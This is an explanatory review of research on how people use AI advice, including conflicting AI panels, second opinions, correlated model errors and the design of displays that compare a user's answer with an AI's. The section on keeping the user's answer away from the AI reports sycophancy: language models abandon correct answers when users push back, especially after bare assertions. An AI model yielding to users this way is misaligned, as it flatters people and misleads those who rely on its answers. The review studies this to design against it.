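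Answering first takes more time, because the person has to work through every case, including those where the AI would have given the same answer, which were about two thirds of the total in the ten datasets. People might save time by giving a careless first answer when they know that help is coming. There was no sign of this in the two-puzzle experiment, where first answers were right 38% of the time, compared with 33% for people who weren't going to see an AI's answer. But the participants had only two puzzles to solve, and a radiologist with a hundred scans to read has much more reason to hurry.

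## What happens when people are shown several conflicting answers

Besides asking people to answer first, a designer can create a conflict by showing them two contradictory answers. If one AI gives the price of the ball as 10 cents and another gives it as 5, even a reader with no opinion knows that at least one is wrong.

That reader might start to doubt both answers and check the arithmetic. They might look for a third AI and go with the majority. Or they might get confused, ignore the advice and guess. Checking should help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Following the majority should make people accept whatever answer most of the AIs give, right or wrong. Confusion should make people less confident and less willing to change their answers, whether or not the advice is right.

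### Panels of one, three and five AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 348 people. In the first, 260 people each judged 50 profiles. Depending on their group, they predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each profile, they gave an answer, read predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right on 35 of the 50 profiles (70%). People's first answers were right 64% of the time.

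Three AIs helped more than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. If their errors were independent, a majority of three such AIs would be right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. The real figures were probably lower, because all the trees were built from the same 500 training cases. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could also have missed a small benefit from the larger panels.

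The table shows how often people adopted the majority's answer when it differed from their first one. The first figure in each cell is for cases where the majority was right, and the second is for cases where it was wrong.

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 59% / 51% | 36% / 27% | 42% / 44% |
| Three AIs, split 2–1 | 46% / 40% | 31% / 25% | 37% / 35% |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 90% / 79% | 54% / 58% | 59% / 68% |
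| Five AIs, split 3–2 | 31% / 32% | 22% / 16% | 24% / 33% |
| Five AIs, split 4–1 | 80% / 49% | 35% / 50% | 43% / 38% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 99% / 80% | 68% / 42% | 63% / 56% |

When all three AIs agreed, over-reliance roughly doubled, but people also accepted far more right answers. In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced overall switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. The drop on income, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. Nemeth found that a sincere human dissenter led people to consider both sides, but there is little sign of that in the three-AI figures. Acceptance of right and wrong answers rose and fell together, so agreement among the AIs mostly changed how willing people were to switch their answers.

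When five AIs split 3–2, people's final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones on any task. Their confidence also fell, for example from 3.8 to 3.2 on a 0–6 scale in the income task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. A simple calculation partly supports their explanation. If each AI is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 7/3, and opposing votes cancel out. A 3–2 split therefore leaves one net vote, so its majority is right 70% of the time, the same as with a 2–1 split or a single AI. A 4–1 split or a unanimous panel of three leaves three net votes, and the majority is right 93% of the time.

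Although the three cases were equivalent, people on the income task switched to a single AI's answer 54% of the time, to a 2–1 majority's 44% and to a 3–2 majority's 30%. The order was the same in the other tasks. Opposing votes made people less willing to switch, even when other votes cancelled them out. Some of that caution may have been sensible, because the profiles the AIs disagreed on may have been harder to judge, making the majority less than 70% reliable.

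The main weakness of the results on consensus is that the researchers assigned people to a panel size but not to a degree of consensus, which varied from profile to profile for the same person. With three AIs, people judging income were already more confident about the unanimous profiles than the others before they saw any advice (3.90 against 3.47). The table therefore mixes the effect of seeing agreement with differences between profiles. Each person got their own random draw of trees, so the AIs must sometimes have agreed about a profile for one person and split over it for another. Comparing responses to those profiles would help separate the two.

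### Evidence or pressure

People may follow a majority because they think it is more likely to be right (informational conformity) or because they feel uncomfortable standing apart from it (normative conformity). In the panel experiment, people reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6, and the ratings were not significantly higher with more AIs. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the six groups that saw several AIs. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", and another described "thinking in terms of majority voting". In the second study, 88 people saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. On average, these features changed neither people's accuracy nor their reliance on the AIs.

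Pressure may matter more on questions without a right answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five AI agents. Every group heard the same arguments, but people who talked to several agents felt more pressure to align with the majority.

### One AI that contradicts itself

A single language model can also give conflicting answers when it is asked the same question more than once. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three AI-generated passages, each arguing for either the United Kingdom (the right answer) or Germany. The researchers assigned the mix of passages at random, which makes this a cleaner test of dissent than the panel experiment.

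Inconsistent passages lowered people's rating of the AI's capability by about 0.16 standard deviations and made them less likely to follow it. When all three passages gave the same answer and it differed from a person's own, 19 of 21 people switched to it. When one passage gave a different answer from the other two, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. They switched about as often when the majority was right (27 of 38) as when it was wrong (11 of 16).

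The effect on comprehension is less clear. People who read inconsistent passages scored about the same on three questions about the content as people who read consistent ones. After adjusting for other factors, including how many of the passages were right, Lee and colleagues found a gain from inconsistency with two passages. But the inconsistent pairs were exactly those with one right and one wrong passage, so no adjustment can separate the effect of inconsistency from that of the share of right passages. With three passages, the researchers could compare a unanimous set with a divided one that had the same majority, and the adjusted scores showed no gain from inconsistency.

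Some people did report thinking again. One wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Another was confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages". The passages for each country paraphrased each other, so the second passage for Germany added no evidence.

A single response can also contradict itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a chatbot. One response included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Their accuracy was 30.3%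 with the contradictory explanations and 16.7% with the consistent ones.

The researchers found these contradictions, rather than planting them, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the difference. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it's unclear whether people would also reject a right answer because of one. Even when the explanation contained a contradiction, about 7 in 10 people accepted the wrong answer.

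### A second opinion on the AI's recommendation

In the first of three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?*, 428 people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. They saw the answers of an AI that was right on 15 of the reviews, and most also saw another person's answers. The table gives the chance that a typical participant followed the AI on a typical review when the second opinion came from someone who usually agreed with the AI. These figures are calculated from the paper's regression.

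| Second opinion | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Supports the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Opposes the AI | 67% | 55% |

People were much less likely to follow the AI when a second opinion opposed it, whether or not the AI was right. A second opinion that supported the AI did not make people more likely to follow it, and when the AI was wrong, people who saw this support followed it less than those who saw no second opinion. This is odd if people judge each review separately. The researchers suggest that people may have used the overall level of agreement to estimate how good the AI was. Someone who had seen the AI and the second opinion conflict on earlier reviews might then trust the AI less even when the two agreed.

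Overall, second opinions from these people lowered over-reliance by 12 points and raised under-reliance by 6. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the 6-point rise applied to three times as many reviews as the 12-point drop, and accuracy did not improve.

These participants can't have done much checking. Each review had 280 to 300 words, but the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, or less than 9 seconds per review. The results probably describe people who used the advice instead of reading the reviews.

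A second experiment, with 516 people, presented the same second opinions as coming from either a person or another AI, and the label made no significant difference. In the third, with 336 people, those offered a second opinion had to request it, and only about a third of them ever did. Among the 31 who requested opinions from people who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who could not request one, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. That is promising, but people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those the researchers matched them with.

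Adding reasons to the opposing answer doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. In *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), 178 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Showing a second model's opposite prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted, reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the first model's prediction and highlights, but did not significantly change accuracy. The highlights showed which words had influenced each model's prediction, but no one could use them to prove that a review was fake.

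### When the parts of one system agree

An AI that combines several kinds of data can also show what each kind suggests on its own. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people, who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. An AI judged each car from its photos, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined judgment, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that agreement between the separate judgments did not predict whether the combined judgment was right. It was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed.

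| Photo and specification judgments | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, not shown | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Conflicted, not shown | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Conflicted, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the two judgments agree made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. Their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones hardly changed (d′ went from 0.23 to 0.17). Accuracy on these cars still rose by 3.8 points, because the AI was usually right. If people followed the AI at the same rates, showing agreement would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

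Seeing the judgments conflict made almost no difference. Perhaps people assumed that the combined judgment had already resolved the conflict. They also never found out which answers were right, so they couldn't learn what a conflict meant. In systems where conflicts between data types do predict errors, people might learn to use them as a warning, but this experiment couldn't test that.

### How much agreement between AIs is worth

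The photo and specification judgments came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. Different models often share mistakes too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

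When someone averages n equally accurate estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as this number of independent estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, and adding more models could never bring that number above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent people.

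A similar formula applies when two models judge whether claims are true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often both accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If both are 30% and the errors are independent, 9% of false claims are accepted by both models. If the errors have a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 17%.

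Choosing models from different families does not help much. In one analysis of the models' internal states, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another analysis, that share rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

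Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that the more often a model's repeated answers agreed, the more likely its most common answer was to be right, although the relationship was weak. But people who see three AIs agree can't easily tell whether they have three pieces of evidence or one.

### Whether the person can check the point in dispute

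Most of these displays changed how often people followed the AI much more than how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. One exception was adding links to sources to some of a chatbot's answers, which Kim and colleagues tested. When the answers had no explanations, links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The links let people check which answer was right instead of giving them another opinion to count.

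Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. People were right 60.1% of the time when they opened at least one and 49.2% when they opened none, but they chose when to click, so opening links may not explain the whole difference. People don't reliably check outside sources when they see signs of doubt, either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one detailed display of a model's uncertainty led people to do fewer internet searches and check fewer links, apparently because they relied on the display instead.

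When a person can check the disputed point, the number of AIs on each side hardly matters. Anyone who divides 213 million by 430 million can reject the claim about Brazil, even if four out of five AIs support it. Checking is much harder when the question is whether two strangers will want a second date or how to treat a patient with sepsis. In the sepsis case, physicians who saw two or three suggested options did about as well as those who saw none.

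A person who can't check the answers can only weigh them as votes, which requires knowing how accurate the AIs are and how often they make the same mistakes. A computer can estimate both from records of past cases, but a person looking at five answers on a screen usually can't. Showing conflicting answers is therefore most likely to help when there are few of them, it's clear where they differ, and the person has the means and time to settle the difference. None of these experiments varied all of those conditions together, so we still don't know how much each one matters.

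## How to show a person's answer beside an AI's

Suppose a user reads a post saying that burglaries in a town doubled in a year, from 200 to 400. Both figures come from police reports, so the user rates the claim true. An AI rates it false because the figure of 200 covers only six months. A good display would lead the user to discover that the first figure covers only half a year. It would also have to work when the AI is the one that has misread a report.

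### Keep the user's answer away from the AI

An AI that knows the user's answer may simply agree with it, because language models tend to go along with what users say. Researchers call this sycophancy. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured it by giving eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, then challenging each model with a different answer taken from another model. The original answer was right about half the time, and when it was wrong, the new answer was right.

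In some tests, the new answer came as a reply from a user. In another, the model received both answers together and had to choose the more accurate one. The table shows the averages, and its last column applies them to the earlier example of a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80%. The two disagree on 38 claims in 100, and the person is right on 14 of those (37%).

| How the model received the other answer | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong | Chance that the person is right after a switch |
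|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C" | 93% | 76% | 42% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 65% | 43% | 47% |
| A full argument for C, as a reply | 66% | 45% | 46% |
| Both arguments side by side | 56% | 31% | 51% |

An assertion with no reasons changed the models' answers more often than a full argument did. When the models compared the arguments side by side, they gave up fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones. One model, GPT-4o mini, instead switched more often when it compared the arguments.

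If the AI in the example gave way to flat assertions at these rates, 31 of the 38 disagreements would disappear. The AI would still disagree on only about 6 of the 24 claims where it could have corrected the person. The two would agree on 93 claims and be right on 74% of them, whereas when the AI answers independently, they are right on 90% of the claims they agree on. The person would learn little from agreement, since they were right 70% of the time anyway.

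These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may change their answers more or less often when they meet disagreement. They also answered before seeing the other view, whereas an AI whose answer is shown beside a user's might see the user's answer first. A team building such a display can measure the effect by giving the AI the same claims with and without a user's answer and counting how many of its answers change.

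A simple remedy is for the system to generate and store the AI's answer before it passes on anything the user has written. It should send the AI the post itself, because a question such as "This is true, isn't it?" reveals the user's view. The stored answer can't address the user's reasons, but the AI could do that later in a fresh conversation, by comparing the two answers without being told whose is whose. Kim and Khashabi recommend a fresh session for correcting a model, but using one to prepare a display for people is an inference from their results.

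### Show the point where the answers part

Two bare answers, "true" and "false", show the user that there is a conflict but give them nothing to check. Adding the AI's confidence, such as "90% sure", doesn't help much with checking. If the figure is accurate, the user can tell how much weight to give the answer, but they still don't learn about the six months. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) notes that people often struggle to judge from stated confidence alone when to trust a prediction.

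Reasons can help if they contain the fact the user is missing. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people rate 40 factual claims as true or false. After each rating, participants could ask for advice and revise their answer. The researchers wrote the advice in eight styles. Overall accuracy rose from 56% to 72%.

Plain statements of the key fact and step-by-step explanations helped most, and accuracy rose by about 22 points with the latter. Advice that included deliberate nonsense also raised accuracy, by about 18 points. The researchers suggest that spotting bad advice made people more careful, but a simpler explanation is that this advice still contained the key facts. One example included nonsense about noble gases being "generous" and high-class, but also the facts the reader needed, that they are odorless and react little.

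Each style came with its own five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims. The study is more useful as a warning against choosing a style by asking users which they like. Their favorite style added distracting context and produced no reliable gain in accuracy. Confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't help.

Some designers hide the AI's recommendation and show only its reasons, hoping that users will work out the answer themselves. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports experiments in which people chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person. In the first, when the AI was wrong, people who saw only its explanation made more errors than people who also saw its recommendation. In the second, among people who don't much enjoy effortful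 thinking, those who saw only explanations learned more but also made more of these errors. They seem to have thought about the explanation and still been misled by it. Each explanation gave a single reason in favor of one option, so people could easily infer the AI's recommendation.

A *contrastive explanation* covers both answers, and says why the AI chose one rather than the other. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built these for a similar task with seven exercises to choose from. They used one model to score exercises as an expert would and another to predict what an ordinary person would choose. The system then compared the two choices on each feature k, such as intensity or the person's goals:

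Δₖ = wₖ · (gₖ(AI's choice) − gₖ(person's likely choice))

Here gₖ measures how well an exercise suits the fictional person on that feature, and wₖ is the weight an expert gives it. The explanation omits features where Δₖ is zero. A positive Δₖ favors the AI's choice, and a negative one favors the person's. If someone wants to lose weight, and the choices are running and pilates, the explanation might be only that running is better cardio exercise.

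In an experiment with 628 people, the researchers compared these explanations with ordinary ones, which justify only the AI's choice.

| | Score on a later test without AI | Accuracy with AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's likely choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's actual choice, after they answered | 43% | 57% | 59% |

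Contrasting the AI's choice with the one the person would probably make taught people more than ordinary explanations did, but didn't make their decisions with the AI's help more accurate. The comparison with no AI is less reliable, because the researchers removed people with very low scores only from the groups with AI. Each test had only five questions. The last test came immediately after the task, so we don't know how long the learning lasts.

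The design gave people little chance to catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the likely human choice shown beside it was wrong too, so the explanation compared two wrong answers. People who answered first could see their own right answer in the explanation, but it then gave reasons why the AI's wrong answer was better. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this made the explanation more persuasive.

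For the burglary claim, the equivalent would be a single line saying that the user's answer assumes both figures cover a full year, while the AI's assumes the first covers six months. The line should leave open who is right. Finding the difference is technically possible. For one of their tests, Kim and Khashabi had a language model find the first point where two arguments diverged and turn it into a short comment. But they used these comments to challenge other models, so it is an inference that such comments would help people. The user would also have to give a reason for their answer, or the system would have to guess one. Asking for only a few words, and only after a disagreement, would limit the extra work for the user.

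### Whether to label the answers

People judged their own arguments more critically when Trouche and colleagues presented those arguments as a stranger's. A display might get some of this benefit by showing the user's reasons and the AI's without saying which are which.

Hiding which answer is the user's is pointless when the display shows only the answers, because the user remembers choosing "true" a few seconds ago. Even with explanations, about half of the people in those experiments said they had noticed the trick. To hide whose reasons are whose, a display would probably have to rewrite both sets in the same style or wait a while before showing them.

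Hiding the labels also removes useful information. In the example, a user who can't judge the reasons could score 80% by following the AI, but with the labels hidden they could only guess between the two answers and score 75%.

Hiding the labels is honest if users are told they are hidden and can reveal them. Attributing the user's answer to someone else, as the experiments did, would be deceptive in a product. A reasonable compromise is to hide the labels while the user compares the reasons, then show them, with both track records, before the final answer. This suggestion is inferred from experiments that used deception, and it may work less well when people know the labels are hidden. The case for hiding labels is stronger when a second person settles the disagreement, because that person has no answer of their own to recognize.

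### When to interrupt

Stopping the user on all 100 claims wastes time on the 62 where the two answers match. Stopping them only when the answers differ reduces this to 38 interruptions, but the display then can't help with the 6 claims where both answers are wrong. Checking a random sample of agreements would at least show how common such errors are.

The system could also keep quiet when the AI is likely to be wrong. Let s be the user's accuracy alone, a their accuracy when they see a right AI answer, b their accuracy when they see a wrong one, and q the chance that the AI is right about this claim. Showing its answer helps when:

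q · a + (1 − q) · b > s, or equivalently q > (s − b) / (a − b)

In the carbohydrate experiment, people were right about 42% of the time alone, 72% when immediately shown a correct AI suggestion, and 8% when immediately shown a wrong one. The AI's answer was therefore worth showing if it had more than a 53% chance of being right. For novice physicians diagnosing lung disease, the same three figures were 77%, 90% and 55%, which puts the threshold at 63%. The formula assumes that users do equally well alone whether the AI is right or wrong, and that the system has a reliable estimate of the AI's chance of being right.

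A system can instead learn from data when to help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained one in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a later version of the paper on choosing between sets of exercises. The system distinguished 64 situations by the type of question, how well the person had done so far, how much they enjoyed thinking, and whether the AI was right. In each, it could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button to request help, or nothing. To maximize immediate accuracy, it learned which option had worked best in each situation. The training data came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions, an average of about 13 decisions for each combination of situation and option.

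The researchers then tested the system in two experiments, with 316 and 964 new people. In both, people helped by the accuracy-maximizing system did better than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking reached 75% accuracy, compared with 59% for people working alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, people who enjoy thinking less reached 77%, compared with 73% for the AI.

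However, the system was given a label marking each AI recommendation as right or wrong. It succeeded largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong, which a real system couldn't do so reliably. With only two options, a system with this label could always be right by recommending the other option whenever the AI was wrong. Harvard's engineering school says in its summary of the research that the system accounts for how confident the AI is, but in the experiments this "confidence" was the label, a simplification that the researchers themselves call unrealistic. The results show that withholding wrong advice helps, but they don't show that a system can identify which advice is wrong.

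In a large experiment reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), people made better decisions when an algorithm advised them only in cases where its advice was predicted to help. The best policy for showing advice may also differ between people. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) found that some unskilled people benefited from a language model on every kind of task, while others benefited only on some.

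Letting users ask for help avoids unwanted interruptions, but many never ask. In the data used to train the exercise system, people who enjoy thinking clicked the help button 52% of the time, and the others 21%. But users may resent a system that decides when to help them. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) compared the two approaches in two studies. In the email study, when help was scarce, average trust was 2.95 if the system chose when to help and 3.40 if the user did. In the image study, trust was similar either way.

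If the AI says nothing both when it agrees and when it is unsure, a user may also mistake its uncertainty for agreement. The screen should distinguish "same answer" from "no reliable answer". This recommendation comes from reasoning about the display and still needs testing. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a useful method for studying how people react to silence, in which an AI skips two of eight financial decisions at random, so that its silence is unrelated to how hard a decision is.

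### What to offer after a disagreement

Once the user knows what the dispute is about, a source that can settle it is probably the most useful thing to show. For the burglary claim, that is the page of the police report that gives the dates. In the experiment described in the previous section, links made people better at accepting right chatbot answers and rejecting wrong ones, though most people never opened a link.

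A general invitation to do research is less promising. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants stated their view, saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look into.

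After about 16 hours of research each, people with GPT-4's suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting its answers. Their research made them more confident in its wrong answers. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

If research helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, average confidence in the wrong ones should fall, even though finding no contradiction can be a good reason for one person to become more confident. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Online material may also have misled people the same way it misled the AI. And experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions given for GPT-4's wrong answers would point a non-expert in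 the right direction. A link to the exact passage in dispute avoids much of this, but only if the system has identified the right passage.

An AI can also ask questions instead of giving answers. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies research on behavior, tested this in a trial with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. The trial, reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), compared four groups. One had no AI, one could consult an ordinary chatbot, one had to consult that chatbot, and one had to consult a "reflective" chatbot. The reflective chatbot asked open questions, such as what the user was assuming, and had instructions not to give solutions.

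One scenario tested whether people judge a choice by its outcome. A taxi driver takes a route that makes drivers late 11% of the time instead of one that makes them late 15% of the time, and the passenger either catches or misses a flight. Without AI, people were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time if the passenger had missed the flight. The difference was 10 points among people who had to use the ordinary chatbot and about 25 among those with the reflective chatbot, which was not significantly different from having no AI. The reflective chatbot didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases tested. The ordinary one significantly reduced three but strengthened the fourth, the effect of a marketing trick. BIT doesn't know exactly why, but one possible cause is that the chatbot could recommend the option the trick was designed to promote.

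Without AI, 94% of people finished, compared with 83% with the optional chatbot, 70% with the compulsory one and 65% with the reflective one. Such differences can make a useless chatbot seem to help. Suppose 50 people in every 100 would show a bias whatever the chatbot did. If it drove away 30 of those 50 and nobody else, the rate among those who remained would be 20 in 70, or 29%. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, dropout could have distorted the results enough to reverse some of them.

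The trial tested open questions in place of advice, not as a response to disagreement. Sabouri and colleagues came closer to testing them as a response, because their participants had already answered. Probing questions about missing information didn't improve accuracy, and people took about 18 seconds longer per claim than when they read the key fact. One question was how Nike and ASICS are connected, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know. A question the user can answer might work better, such as "What period does the first figure cover?" next to a link to the report. That is an inference, and a test should compare the question with simply stating the period.

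If an AI gives way when the user argues with it, that is only weak evidence that the user was right. In the first table, the chance that the person was right was 37% overall and 42% when the model gave way to a flat assertion. An AI that argues back can persuade the user to give up a right answer for a wrong one. If the display allows discussion, it should keep both original answers visible and record any change in the AI's answer as a response to pressure unless the user supplied new evidence. This advice, too, is inferred from tests on models.

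### When the user has no answer

If someone who knows nothing about burglaries in the town has to choose an answer, the screen will show their guess as if it were a judgment.

People without an answer often defer to the AI, which can make a human and an AI look like a good team. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and suggest that people often answered what they knew and deferred on the rest, without examining the model's answers much. On factual questions, people averaged 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations.

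Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, recognizes which ones those are, and copies the AI on the rest. If the AI is right on a share aₖ of the questions the person knows, the gain over following the AI every time is:

gain = k · (1 − aₖ)

| Questions the person knows | AI's accuracy on those | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 12 points |
| 40% | 95% | 2 points |
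| 10% | 99% | 0.1 points |

People correct an AI only where they know better, so its other errors go uncorrected. As AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes on questions that people can answer, and people use it for harder questions, where they know less. Both changes reduce the gain from people's corrections. A good overall score doesn't show whether anyone can catch the mistakes that remain.

A display should offer an "I don't know" button. When someone presses it, the system should treat the result as the AI's answer alone, not as agreement between two judges. If the claim matters, the system can then send the user to a source or pass the claim to someone who knows the subject. Some people will press the button to avoid thinking. Requiring a short look at the evidence first might reduce this, but both the button and this requirement are inferences.

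### How to test the display

Overall accuracy is not enough to judge a display, because people can behave very differently and get the same score. The table uses the 100 claims from the earlier example to show how many final answers would be right under three imaginary displays.

| Who was right at first | Claims | Display A | Display B | Display C | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
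| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the user | 14 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 24 | 9 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | 100 | 77 | 77 | 85 | 80 |

Displays A and B both score 77%. With A, users mostly keep their own answers, making 9 changes for the better and 2 for the worse. With B, they mostly defer to the AI, making 17 for the better and 10 for the worse. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing each display with following the AI every time, and only C beats that. Comparing A only with users working alone would show a gain of 7 points, but not that copying the AI would have gained 10.

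Some recent experiments measure these outcomes separately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measures how often people agree with right AI answers and how often they recover from wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares recommendations with displays of evidence alone, using d′ (discrimination) and c (reluctance).

The cases that matter most for safety, where the user is right and the AI is wrong, are the rarest in the table, so a test needs many claims. A user who rates 40 claims would meet only about 6 such cases, and a study with 20 users would have about 110 to compare across designs. As a baseline, another group should answer twice without seeing any AI answer. The analysis should count everyone who started, because a display can look better than it is if it makes impatient users quit.

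The comparison should also include time. If display C adds 20 seconds to each of the 38 disagreements, it takes nearly 13 more minutes per 100 claims and yields 5 more right answers than copying the AI. That may be worthwhile for a newsroom but not for someone scrolling through posts. Testing users later without the AI can show whether they are also learning to judge claims themselves. Evaluators should repeat the evaluation with harder claims and whenever the AI changes, because people who outperform one model when using a display can do worse than a better model alone.
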